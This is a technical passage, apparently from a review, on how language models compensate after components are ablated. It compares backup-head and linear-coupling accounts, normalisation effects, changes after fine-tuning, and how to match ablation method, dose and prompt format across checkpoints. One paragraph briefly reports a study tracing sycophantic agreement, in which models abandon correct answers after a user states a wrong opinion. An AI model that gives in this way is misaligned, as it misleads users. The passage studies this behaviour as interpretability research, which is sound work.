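Other heads became stronger when they received their own output, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. Rushing and Nanda point out that some circuits depend on several specialised steps in a fixed order, such as the circuit whose heads steer the name movers away from "John". It is hard to see how a model could repeat such a sequence in every layer. They also cite induction heads as apparently unrepaired, but the 2026 results on those heads make this a weak objection. Repair through normalisation doesn't need the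 hypothesis to explain it, because it is a by-product of dividing by *S*. The hypothesis makes compensation less surprising, but it doesn't predict how much of a given head's contribution a model will restore, so it helps little in interpreting a difference between two checkpoints.

### Dormant backups or a standing coupling

Researchers disagree about whether backups switch on after an ablation or are active all along. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant components that become important once the primary ones are removed. They prove that a component could have no effect in the unablated model yet matter after the removal. Before the removal, its activation, gradient and own ablation effect would not distinguish it from an irrelevant component. The proof does not show that trained models contain such components.

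Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate head twice, once with the primary heads present and once without them, and rank the candidates by how much the ablation effect grows. In GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen backup name mover ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the unablated model alone. The result depends on which heads they remove. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that most closely matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. When they removed one of these sets instead of the name movers, a backup ranked above another head only about 40% of the time, no better than the 50% expected from a random ranking.

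Ahmad and colleagues argue that later components already respond to the primary component in the ordinary run, by a fixed amount per unit of its signal, and that an ablation reveals this response rather than switching on a new one. A single ablation can't test the idea, because it gives only one point beyond the ordinary run. A proportional response and one that switches on at a threshold could both fit that point.

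They therefore varied the strength of the intervention. Four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, classified factual statements as true or false. Each statement was paired with one that had the opposite answer and differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the verdict, and they used these as the primary components.

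The *dose* states how far an intervention moves a primary neuron's activation from its value on one prompt towards its value on the partner prompt. If the activation is *a* on the original prompt and *a*′ on its partner, and *m* is the midpoint between them, then setting the activation to *v* gives

dose = 2(*m* − *v*)/(*a*′ − *a*).

The dose is +1 in the ordinary run, 0 at the midpoint, where the neuron favours neither answer, and −1 when the neuron has its value from the partner prompt. A lower dose means a stronger intervention. For example, if the activation is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on its partner, setting it to 2.5 gives a dose of 0.5. Zero, mean and resample ablation also correspond to doses, but which doses depends on the data.

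At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much various *directions* contributed to the margin. A direction here is a fixed vector that a single neuron, or one part of an attention head or MLP, writes to the residual stream. They replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner prompt and recorded how much margin the model lost. In the partner run, the primary neuron was at the mirror-image dose. The result includes effects that pass through later components, so it isn't a direct effect. Between doses of +1 and −1, it roughly followed a straight line:

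*E*(dose) = own + γ × dose.

Here *own* is what the direction contributes when the primary neuron is at its midpoint, and γ is the strength of the coupling between the direction and the neuron. A direction with a negative γ is a *counterweight*: its contribution rises as the primary signal weakens. A direction with a positive γ is a *relay*, which passes the signal on and so adds to the damage.

One neuron in layer 31 of the Mistral model has an *own* value of −0.39 and a γ of −0.40. According to the line, it lowers the margin by 0.79 in the ordinary run, by 0.39 at the midpoint, and by almost nothing at a dose of −1. A researcher who moved the primary neuron to the midpoint would count 0.40 of repair from this neuron, even though it still pushes the model away from the correct answer. Copy suppression and anti-erasure have the same form.

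Of the 81 directions that the primary neurons could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio is weak evidence about models in general, because Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsehood. They then tested doses of 0.5 and −0.5, which they had not used to fit the lines. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance at these doses, depending on the model.

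The test is good evidence against a sharp threshold, but it doesn't show that the response is linear. The new doses lie between the fitted ones, and Ahmad and colleagues report that a quadratic curve predicted the results more accurately than a straight line did. They regard the curvature as real but small. The response flattens beyond a dose of −1, where the line predicts too large an effect.

Ahmad and colleagues used the same method in GPT-2 small, where they changed the signal of name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten later heads responded in proportion, all as counterweights. Head 10.7 had the strongest coupling, with a γ of −0.89, seven times as large as the next. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response. The response of the remaining head, 11.10, was clearly curved, but it became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled head 10.7. McDougall and colleagues had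 already found that ablating 10.7 makes 11.10 compensate. The response of one compensating head can therefore depend on whether another can respond.

The two accounts conflict less than their language suggests. A head with an *own* value of 0.3 and a γ of −0.3 would contribute zero in the ordinary run and 0.3 at the midpoint. It would look dormant in the ordinary run, even though its coupling to the primary component never changes. This would explain why Gong and colleagues need to remove the primary heads to find the backups, and why the backups' response increased steadily, with no threshold, as they scaled down the name movers.

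The coupling account fits the evidence on this point better. The backups in GPT-2 small contribute before any ablation, so "dormant" is inaccurate for them as a group. A fixed coupling also explains why some later components support the answer more after an ablation while others oppose it less. Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the size of γ from the weights alone, by comparing the direction in which a primary neuron writes with the directions that a later component reads (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models). The same comparison predicted each direction's contribution in the ordinary run about as well, so it isn't specific to compensation.

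However, the evidence for a straight-line coupling comes from one true-or-false task and one circuit in GPT-2 small. The formula also describes the response without explaining it. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether a direction's contribution changes because its own activation changes or because later components use its output differently. In addition, a coupling measured with one intervention may not predict the response to another. Head 10.6's direct effect triples when Gong and colleagues delete all three name movers, but the head doesn't respond measurably when Ahmad and colleagues change the signal of two. This doesn't refute either account, because the studies differ in the intervention, the heads they target and the effect they measure.

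The disagreement also affects which components belong in a description of the unablated model. Edin and colleagues argue that a component should not be credited for an output if it starts contributing only after an ablation. A counterweight already contributes in the ordinary run, so a researcher comparing two checkpoints' circuits has reason to include it in both. Ahmad and colleagues found that the same directions also respond in the base versions of their four models.

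### Why the estimates for normalisation differ

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation, far less than the 30% from Rushing and Nanda. One reason is the intervention. Rushing and Nanda delete a head's contribution, which usually shortens the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues replace the primary neuron's signal with the opposite one. If an intervention adds a vector *d* to the stream *r*, then

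new squared length = old squared length + 2(*r* · *d*) + squared length of *d*.

The middle term is negative when *d* points against the stream, as it does in both cases, but the last term is always positive and grows with the square of the intervention's size. A large swap can therefore make the stream longer. Ahmad and colleagues measured the ratio *S*/*S*′ in three of their four models and found it was between 0.99 and 1.08 at a dose of −1. When they moved the activation four times as far, the ratio fell to 0.93 in Gemma and 0.89 in Qwen on true statements, so normalisation shrank the other contributions there.

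The two percentages also measure different things. The 30% is everything that rescaling adds to the correct token's logit, as a share of the head's direct effect. The 4.5% is the largest share of the change in a single neuron's contribution that rescaling could explain, among three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues examined closely. It occurred at the most extreme dose, and it leaves out the effect of rescaling on the rest of the margin. With a ratio of 1.08, the highest at a dose of −1, rescaling alone would add 0.4 to a margin of 5. The 4.5% is therefore good evidence that these neurons really change their contribution, but not that normalisation restores little of the margin.

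Ahmad and colleagues say that their check doesn't apply to deletion. Gong and colleagues ran a more relevant test for that case, zero-ablating the name movers in GPT-2 small while holding the normalisation factors at their values from the ordinary run. The backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects, so most of their response doesn't depend on rescaling. For the other heads, the average growth fell below zero, which suggests that normalisation had made many unrelated heads look like backups.

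## Whether fine-tuning changes the amount of compensation

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which affect how strongly later components respond to an ablation, so it would be surprising if compensation always stayed the same. Only two studies appear to have measured compensation both before and after fine-tuning. Both found a difference, but in one of them the direction of the change depends on whether compensation is measured as the logits restored or as a share of the logits lost.

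### GPT-2 small trained on the Mary-and-John task

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 sentences of the Mary-and-John type for between 1 and 100 epochs (passes through the data). They measured self-repair for head 9.9, one of the three name movers, by applying Rushing and Nanda's definition to the margin. The restored amount rose roughly linearly with training until an abrupt change, which they call a phase shift. They conclude that fine-tuning strengthens self-repair.

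The evidence that fine-tuning changes the amount of compensation is a single curve for a single head, without confidence intervals. The curve tracks the amount restored rather than the share of the head's direct effect. Chhabra and colleagues report that head 9.9 wrote much more strongly to the output after fine-tuning, so there was more to restore. If a head's direct effect grows from 2 to 6 and later components restore half of it in both checkpoints, the restored amount grows from 1 to 3. The rising curve is therefore compatible with a constant share.

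The final normalisation could also add to the rise, because it restores an amount proportional to the margin, and the margin grew enormously. The last column below is an illustrative calculation that assumes the normalisation enlarges what is left after an ablation by 2% in every checkpoint.

| Epochs of fine-tuning | Margin | Margin relative to base | Added by a 2% rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.55 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
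| 1 | 6.32 | 1.8 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 3.3 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 4.4 | 0.31 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 5.5 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 7.6 | 0.54 |

Margins this large are unusual. Chhabra and colleagues trained on one narrow task and measured the margin on the same kind of sentence. They also examined versions of GPT-2 that other people had fine-tuned on general material, with margins of 5.39 after instruction tuning, 4.5 after training on mathematics papers and 3.46 after training on Wikipedia text. These versions are closer to the checkpoints most people compare, but Chhabra and colleagues did not measure self-repair in them.

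Chhabra and colleagues suggest dropout and a growing number of backup heads as causes of the stronger self-repair, and say that both need further investigation. Self-repair doesn't require dropout, since the Chinchilla model compensated without it. Repeating the fine-tuning without dropout would test whether dropout contributes to the increase.

The evidence for more backups is also indirect. Head 10.10 was one of the eight backup name movers in the base checkpoint. After three epochs, its direct contribution had risen from 0.4 to 1.8, and it attended to names and copied them much as the original name movers did. But compensation requires head 10.10 to contribute even more when head 9.9 is ablated, and a larger contribution in the ordinary run doesn't show that. Fine-tuning could even weaken the compensation, if head 10.10 already does in the ordinary run what it used to do only after an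 ablation.

The negative name movers are a more likely source of extra compensation. Training on the task strengthened them, even though they lower the correct name's logit, and they stayed strong over long training. The more they suppress the correct name in the ordinary run, the more suppression an ablation of the name movers can remove.

This opposition survived even when Chhabra and colleagues trained the model to give the wrong answer. They changed the sentences so that John gave the drink to John, and within five epochs the average margin fell from 3.55 to −11.06. Head 9.9 now raised the logit of the repeated name, and the negative name mover 11.10 lowered it. They found this counterintuitive because head 11.10 had previously lowered the other name and could have continued to do so. But copy suppression would predict this result, since a copy-suppressing head lowers the logit of whichever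 name the earlier layers favour. Although Chhabra and colleagues did not measure self-repair in this model, the result suggests that fine-tuning can reverse what the primary components write while the components that oppose them adapt.

In another experiment, Chhabra and colleagues ablated whole groups of heads, using only heads from the original circuit so that both checkpoints lost the same ones. The margin fell by much more in the fine-tuned checkpoint. This can happen even if self-repair is stronger after fine-tuning. If a group's direct effect grows from 2 to 6 and the share restored by self-repair grows from 50% to 60%, the fall in the margin still increases from 1.0 to 2.4.

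The larger fall is hard to interpret on its own because the margin was already 3.3 times its original size after three epochs. Ablating a group that supplies the same fraction of the margin as before would therefore lower the margin by 3.3 times as much. Chhabra and colleagues also measured the fall within each checkpoint's circuit rather than in the full model, so their measurement excludes any compensation from components outside the circuit.

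### Four base models and their instruction-tuned versions

Ahmad and colleagues made the other direct comparison by repeating their true-or-false experiment in the base versions of their four instruction-tuned models. They gave both versions of each model the same prompts, without the usual chat formatting, and used only pairs of statements that both versions answered correctly. In each version they intervened on the same primary neurons and measured the response of the same later neurons.

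The neurons that Ahmad and colleagues highlight as compensators responded in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of every model. In Llama and Qwen, their order of strength was also the same in both versions. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that pretraining produces this kind of compensation and that instruction-tuned models inherit it. Their data support that conclusion well, but it is less clear whether tuning strengthens or weakens the compensation.

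The table gives the number of statement pairs, the size of the whole verdict in the ordinary run, and the contribution of one prominent compensating neuron after the strongest intervention. The last column is the share of the erased margin that the compensating neurons restored. Each cell gives the value for the base version first, then the value for the instruction-tuned version.

| Model | Pairs | Size of verdict | Contribution of one neuron | Share restored |
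|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 240 | 2.0 / 8.4 | 0.09 / 0.28 | not reported |
| Gemma 2 9B | 535 | 2.8 / 9.8 | 3.79 / 3.97 | 11–13% / 6–9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 470 | 6.2 / 18.9 | 7.15 / 8.74 | 22–27% / 9–10% |
| Mistral 7B | 423 | 1.8 / 12.4 | 1.65 / 3.00 | 24–25% / 8–11% |

Compensation measured in logits is mostly stronger after instruction tuning, with a few exceptions, such as two Gemma neurons that contribute more in the base version. It is weaker after tuning when measured as a share, in all three models for which Ahmad and colleagues report that figure.

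The answer reverses because fine-tuning increased the verdict more than the response. In Mistral, the neuron's contribution grew by a factor of 1.8, while the verdict grew by a factor of 6.9. The corresponding factors were 1.2 and 3.1 in Qwen, and 1.05 and 3.5 in Gemma. Llama has no reported share, but its neuron's contribution grew by a factor of about 3 and its verdict by a factor of about 4.

The restored share is more useful than the amount restored in logits for comparing ablation effects, because the share determines how far an ablation understates a component's contribution. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the margin in both checkpoints, and the restored share falls from 25% to 10%. Ablating the head lowers the margin by 1.5 in the base checkpoint and 1.8 in the fine-tuned one, so the head would seem more important after fine-tuning, even though its contribution had not changed. A neuron's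 response can also grow in logits while the restored share falls, so reporting only the growth would be accurate but could lead readers to think the share had risen.

Ahmad and colleagues calculate these percentages by dividing by the margin actually lost, after compensation, so they differ from the restored share *r* in the formula for the measured effect of an ablation, which is a share of the direct effect removed. The percentages also seem to be averages over several neurons. In a separate check on 50 pairs, a single neuron in the instruction-tuned Gemma restored 17% of the erased margin on true statements and 25% on false ones, compared with the 6 to 9% reported for the compensating neurons in general. The percentages are safer for comparing two versions of a model than for estimating the total compensation in either.

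Ahmad and colleagues identified both the primary and the compensating neurons in the instruction-tuned models, which might also affect the comparison. The primary neurons may account for less of the verdict in the base versions. Moving them would then erase less of the margin, and dividing by that smaller loss would make the base share too large. But the list of compensating neurons may omit some that compensate only in the base version, which would make the base share too small. It isn't clear which bias is larger, but selecting the neurons separately in each version would help to find out.

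Requiring both versions to be correct also removes many statements for Llama. Its instruction-tuned version answered 532 pairs correctly, but only 240 remain, presumably the ones the base version finds easiest. The restriction hardly matters for Qwen, which keeps 470 of 478 pairs and still shows a large gap between the two shares. The strongest interventions are also a limitation, because they push the primary neurons far beyond any value they take on real prompts. In Mistral, however, the base version's share was 24 to 25% at every strength tested, so the gap in that model doesn't depend on the extreme settings.

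Both studies show that components which oppose the answer can become stronger during fine-tuning. In ordinary runs, the Gemma neuron in the table lowered the verdict by 1.02 in the base version and by 2.20 in the tuned version. In Llama, two neurons that had little effect on the verdict in the base version clearly opposed it after tuning. However, one of Qwen's main compensating neurons opposed the verdict less after tuning, by 1.71 instead of 2.95.

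The two studies' results on the amount of compensation are also consistent, because both mostly found that more logits were restored after fine-tuning. Only Ahmad and colleagues report the share of the direct effect that was restored, and that share fell. Nobody seems to have published this share for GPT-2 small at each stage of fine-tuning, although Chhabra and colleagues measured the direct effects needed to calculate it.

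### Resistance to ablation after medical fine-tuning

Some fine-tuned models tolerate damage better, which is a less direct sign that compensation has changed. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) compared base, instruction-tuned and medical versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The study zeroed the MLP neurons with the highest average activation on medical articles and measured how far the models' scores on medical benchmarks fell.

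On average, removing the top 1% of neurons lowered performance by 20%, removing the top 5% by 62.6%, and removing all of them by 93%. The instruction-tuned and medical versions withstood the 1% removal better than the base versions, especially in the Llama family. Since the general instruction-tuned models were also more robust, medical knowledge can't be the whole reason.

Stronger compensation would produce this pattern, but so would several other changes:

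- The fine-tuned models may have larger margins. If an ablation takes 3 logits off every margin, a model that preferred the right answer by 2 now gets the question wrong, while one that preferred it by 6 still gets it right.
- They may rely less on the most active neurons, which would be a mechanism change.
- They may be better at keeping to the required answer format when damaged. Tanwar and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step and present the answer in a set form, which instruction-tuned models have practised.

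Tanwar and colleagues also found that the versions of a model activate similar proportions of neurons, and largely the same ones. This makes it less likely that the ablation hit completely different neurons in each version, but a neuron can be active in both and matter much more in one. Benchmark scores cannot separate these explanations. That would require at least the margin in each version and the direct effect of the removed neurons.

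### Reinforcement learning and preference training

No published study appears to have measured self-repair before and after reinforcement learning or preference training alone. The comparison by Ahmad and colleagues can't isolate the effect of either, because developers often combine supervised and preference training to produce an instruction-tuned model. Two other studies provide indirect evidence.

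In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared four models of about 7 billion parameters before and after further training. Three used online reinforcement learning, in which a model generates new answers during training and learns from their scores. The fourth used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers that stay the same for long stretches of training. They used gradients to estimate how much removing each connection between components would change the loss.

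After online reinforcement learning, the connections were generally stronger, and their strength was spread more evenly. On grade-school mathematics problems, with the longest stretch of each answer that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the average strength rose by 13% in the DeepSeek model and 20% in the Mistral model. It fell by 1% in the model trained with DPO, although the strength also became more evenly spread there. Zhang and colleagues interpret the changes after online reinforcement learning as more redundant information flow.

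This redundancy might allow more compensation, but the study didn't ablate anything. A model can spread a computation over many connections without any of them strengthening when another is removed. The estimates also depend on the model's confidence in its answers, which further training can change. At most, the study gives a reason to test whether online reinforcement learning increases compensation and DPO doesn't.

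*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* disrupted individual heads in versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained to answer science questions. For each head, the paper measured *necessity*, how much disrupting the head lowers the answer's log-probability, and *sufficiency*, how much of the behaviour remains when only that head is kept. Supervised fine-tuning produced a cluster of heads that scored high on both. After reinforcement learning, the scores were spread out much as in the original model.

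The paper concludes that supervised fine-tuning concentrates the new behaviour in a few specialised heads, while reinforcement learning distributes it. The high sufficiency scores support this, since they indicate that these heads can produce much of the behaviour alone. The high necessity scores are more ambiguous. A head's necessity is an ablation effect, so it rises if the head contributes more or if the other heads compensate less for its loss. If supervised fine-tuning weakened this compensation and reinforcement learning preserved it, the necessity scores would look the same. Measuring the direct effects of the specialised heads would show how much of the increase comes from the heads themselves.

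### Heads that replace each other during pretraining

Pretraining offers a longer record of how components change, because some developers publish many checkpoints of the same model. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits for four simple tasks as the Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens. Once a model had learned a task, its performance rarely declined much, even though the attention heads used for the task sometimes changed.

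In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the model's main *successor head*, which recognises items in a sequence, such as "Thursday", and predicts the next one. It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 gained it. Circuits in the larger models tended to be more stable.

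The procedure for the Mary-and-John task hardly changed even as the heads performing it changed. Tigges and colleagues checked this by measuring how much each step of the circuit depended on the expected type of head. Name movers and copy-suppressing heads consistently accounted for more than 70% of the effect at the last step. Someone who ablated head 4.6 at 10 billion tokens and again at 100 billion would probably see its effect disappear, and might wrongly conclude that the model had found a new way to do the task.

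Tigges and colleagues consider it plausible that self-repair helps keep performance stable during these changes, but leave the question to future work. Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, with the weights fixed. Replacement over billions of tokens could instead happen because the loss rises slightly when one head weakens, and further training then strengthens another. Ablating head 4.6 shortly before it stops acting as a name mover could distinguish the two explanations. If the heads that later replace it immediately contribute more, self-repair could have kept performance stable during the transition; if they don't, training must have built the replacement.

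Some evidence also suggests that the capacity for compensation changes during pretraining. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* measured how much copy-suppressing heads lower the margin when nothing is ablated. This limits how much of the margin they can restore after an ablation, unless they begin to support the answer. The heads lower the margin by about 1.1 logits, or a quarter, in the final version of Pythia-410M, but by only 0.2 logits, or 5%, in Pythia-12B. For ablations that remove 0.5 logits of direct effect, weaker suppression restored about 73% of the loss in the smaller model and little more than 10% in the larger one.

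The authors then tracked suppression through the training of four Pythia models. Changes in suppression broadly matched changes in what they call *overshoot*, the extent to which the middle layers favour the correct name more strongly than the final output does. In some periods both grew, and in others both levelled off or declined. The authors suggest that models develop suppression to correct the overshoot, but they can't establish the cause because they didn't intervene in training. They also didn't measure how much of an ablation's effect each intermediate checkpoint repairs.

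If the same link holds in fine-tuning, a change in suppression might give early warning of a change in compensation, since one can measure it without an ablation, but it would not be enough by itself. Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppressing heads in their Pythia circuits help with the task because they mainly suppress the wrong name, whereas *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports that they reduce the margin. The two studies selected heads in different ways, which may explain the disagreement. One should check which name these heads suppress in each checkpoint before predicting how they will affect an ablation.

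## Matching the ablation and the scale across checkpoints

Two checkpoints can show different ablation effects because of the experimental setup, even if fine-tuning changed neither the mechanism nor the compensation. For example, the base checkpoint may perform poorly with the prompt format, or the same replacement value may be a more drastic intervention in one checkpoint than in the other. The fine-tuned checkpoint may also have larger logits.

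### Prompts that both checkpoints answer correctly

An ablation can only damage a behaviour that the checkpoint has, so researchers usually keep only the prompts that both checkpoints answer correctly. Keeping each checkpoint's own correct prompts would be worse because the fine-tuned checkpoint usually answers more of the hard ones, so the two averages would cover different prompts.

The shared set still introduces a selection bias. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) derives its size for tests of whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. The same formula applies to an ablation:

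average effect on kept prompts − average effect on all prompts = (covariance between a prompt's effect and whether it is kept) / (share of prompts kept).

The bias is zero if the ablation has the same average effect on kept and discarded prompts. Suppose instead that half the prompts are easy and half are hard. The fine-tuned checkpoint answers every prompt, while the base checkpoint answers all the easy ones but only a fifth of the hard ones.

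| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All prompts | Kept prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share kept | 100% | 20% | 60% | |
| Ablation effect, base | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| Ablation effect, fine-tuned | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The covariance in the base checkpoint is −0.2, so its average over the kept prompts is too low by 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. The checkpoints differ by 0.5 over all prompts but by only 0.17 over the kept ones. If the effect were larger on hard prompts in both checkpoints, both averages would be too low by the same amount and the difference would be correct.

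A margin exists even when the model's answer is wrong, so one can repeat the analysis on all prompts and see whether the difference between checkpoints changes. It also helps to report how many prompts remain and to give separate results for easy and hard prompts.

Some comparisons require a stricter filter. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) kept only questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user stated a wrong opinion. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on questions that passed this filter for both. The effects of individual heads correlated between the two versions at 0.68 in one group of heads and 0.96 in the other, and the early heads had more than twice the effect after tuning. These results apply to questions on which both versions give in to the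 user, which may be a small and unusual part of the original set.

### A format that both checkpoints can read

Both checkpoints should receive the same text, but that isn't enough if only one of them has learned to use the format. Instruction-tuned models are trained with a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Gupta and colleagues found that four of six base models rarely answered correctly in their chat template, which left few questions on which they could give in and abandon a correct answer. When both versions were tested in the chat template, tuning seemed to make four of the models give in more often. In plain text, this increase reversed or disappeared in three of those four.

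A little training can change how a model behaves in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 general assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading suggestion. In chat format, the resulting model followed wrong suggestions at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. A difference measured only in chat format may therefore come mostly from the base checkpoint's lack of training on the template.

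Plain text is the safer choice for the main comparison. The fine-tuned checkpoint's chat format can be a separate condition, because people use the model that way. The two conditions may give quite different margins. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models in both formats. The chat template greatly enlarged the margin measure in the 3B and 7B instruction-tuned models, but the tuned version scored higher than its base version in both formats.

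The answer tokens also need checking in each checkpoint. Gupta and colleagues usually compared the logits of the answer letters. The letter with the highest logit matched the answer that the instruction-tuned models wrote on 94 to 100% of prompts, but it matched less often for base models in plain text. In OLMo-2, tuning appeared to raise the rate of giving in from 0.33 to 0.43. The increase was statistically significant when they compared letter logits (*p* = 0.04) but not when they scored the written answers (*p* = 0.21).

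Fine-tuning can also change which spelling of an answer a model is most likely to produce. In their true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues averaged the logits of several forms of each word, such as "true", "True" and "TRUE", with and without a leading space, so a shift between forms affects the margin less.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

A component's output is its average across prompts plus a variation that differs from prompt to prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* points out that zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. So if fine-tuning changes a head's average output, the effect of zero ablation can change even when the head carries the same information about each prompt.

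The table compares the three standard methods. Its second column gives Rushing and Nanda's figures for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest.

| Ablation | Tokens on which the residual stream became shorter | Noise from the replacement | Distance from normal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | None | Often large, because few components normally output zero |
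| Mean | 98.75% | Little, with a large reference set | Usually moderate, but the average may match no real output |
| Resample | 90.66% | High, because it depends on the prompt drawn | Small for the component alone, but the output belongs to another prompt |

The percentages count tokens and don't give the size of the change, so a checkpoint comparison also needs the ratio of the final normalisation's scaling factors before and after the ablation. If the ratio is 1.02 in one checkpoint and 1.06 in the other, part of the difference in compensation comes from rescaling.

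*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists other ablation methods, including optimal ablation, which inserts the constant that minimises the model's loss, and adding random noise to the input embeddings. Its main experiments use zero ablation, but it notes that zero is an arbitrary value and repeats the experiments with mean ablation. Optimal ablation would require fitting a separate constant in each checkpoint, which makes it harder to treat the checkpoints identically.

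Sometimes the choice of ablation method doesn't change the result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied heads that let a model pick up the rule of adding one to the answer of an ordinary sum. Zero ablation, mean ablation and replacing the heads' outputs with those from a matched prompt all reduced accuracy on the altered sums to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%. This is good evidence that the heads are needed for the rule. But every score was at its minimum or maximum, so the experiment couldn't show whether one method was more damaging than another.

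In other cases the type of ablation matters a lot. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trained models so that fewer connections carried a given behaviour, then ablated all the other connections. Circuits that worked when the ablated connections carried activations from a corrupted prompt could fail when they carried averages. On a task about Python documentation, accuracy under mean ablation was 0.00 for a circuit in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.92 for one in Llama-3.2-1B. The paper uses the same type of ablation throughout its comparisons of circuit size. This is a minimum requirement, but it doesn't guarantee that the intervention is equally strong in every model.

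Choosing the ablation method that shows the clearest difference is also risky. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation for its main results after finding that mean ablation often barely separated groups of heads. It interprets the large effects only as evidence of what happens when a head's output is removed completely. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the ablation before they look at the difference between checkpoints and reporting a second type alongside it.

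### A specialisation that disappeared under another ablation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether Pythia models use different circuits to copy common and rare words. They extracted circuits for four bands of word frequency and a mixed control condition. The circuits contained different connections, which looked like specialisation.

To test this, they took the connections common to all five conditions and added those found only for one band. If these extra connections were specialised, they should improve copying more for their own band than for the others. When everything outside the circuit was resample-ablated, the extra connections improved copying for their own band by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than for the others, a statistically significant advantage in all five models. With zero ablation, the advantage was at most 1.2 points and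 reversed in two models. With mean ablation, it was not significant in any model.

Makou and colleagues conclude that the small advantage came from resample ablation rather than real specialisation. The results under the other two methods support this only weakly. With zero ablation, the three largest models could hardly do the task, so there was almost no performance left to compare. With mean ablation, the estimated advantage in those three models was larger than with resample ablation, at about 5 to 7 points, but too variable to be significant.

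Their broader conclusion that the circuits do the same job has better support. Even with resample ablation, connections found for only one band helped the other bands at least 81% as much as they helped their own.

Makou and colleagues discuss the statistical problem in a second experiment, on subject-verb agreement. One of five models had a significant advantage of 1.9 points under resample ablation and only 0.2 under zero ablation, yet a direct test found no reliable difference between the methods. When comparing checkpoints, if fine-tuning appears to change a head's effect under one ablation but not under another, one should likewise test whether the two estimated changes differ from each other, because a significant change under one ablation and a nonsignificant change under the other do not establish that they differ.

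### The same ablation can be a different dose

Ahmad and colleagues' dose measures how strong the same ablation is in each checkpoint. It equals 2(*m* − *v*)/*D*, where *v* is the value the ablation inserts, *m* is the midpoint of the component's activations on an original prompt and its matched partner, and *D* is the partner activation minus the original one. The dose is +1 without ablation and −1 when the ablation inserts the partner activation.

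Suppose a neuron's activations on the two prompts are 4 and −2 in the base checkpoint and 4 and 0 in the fine-tuned one. A later component has a coupling of −1 in both checkpoints, so its contribution to the margin rises by 1 for each unit the dose falls.

| | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on original and partner prompts | 4 and −2 | 4 and 0 |
| Midpoint *m* | 1 | 2 |
| Difference *D* | −6 | −4 |
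| Dose of zero ablation | −0.33 | −1 |
| Response to zero ablation | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Value to insert for a dose of 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Response at a dose of 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Zero ablation produces 50% more compensation in the fine-tuned checkpoint than in the base checkpoint, although the same rule links dose to response in both. Zero is the partner value in the fine-tuned checkpoint, but in the base checkpoint it is only two thirds of the way from the original value to the partner value. At a matched dose of 0, the responses are equal.

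Mean ablation has a similar problem. If the reference set contains equal numbers of prompts with each answer, the dose averages about 0 over all pairs. If three quarters of the reference prompts share the studied prompt's answer, the average is about +0.5, and much of the signal remains. The dose for a single pair can also be extreme when the two activations are close, because the formula divides by their difference. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, it reached a magnitude of 5.1. Fine-tuning that brings the activations closer would make extreme doses more common.

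The dose of resample ablation depends on the *donor*, the prompt that supplies the replacement. A donor with the same answer gives a dose near +1, which is almost no intervention, and one with the opposite answer gives a dose near −1. A balanced set of donors therefore produces doses with a variance of at least 1, and Ahmad and colleagues measured 1.35 to 2.48. Using the same donors in both checkpoints prevents a chance difference in donors from looking like an effect of fine-tuning.

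The averages and donor activations should normally come from the checkpoint under ablation, computed on the same prompts for both checkpoints. If the neuron's averages equal the midpoints in the table, 1 in the base checkpoint and 2 in the fine-tuned one, inserting each checkpoint's own average gives a dose of 0. Inserting the base average into both would still give a dose of 0 in the base checkpoint, but 2(2 − 1)/(−4) = −0.5 in the fine-tuned one, so the interventions would no longer match.

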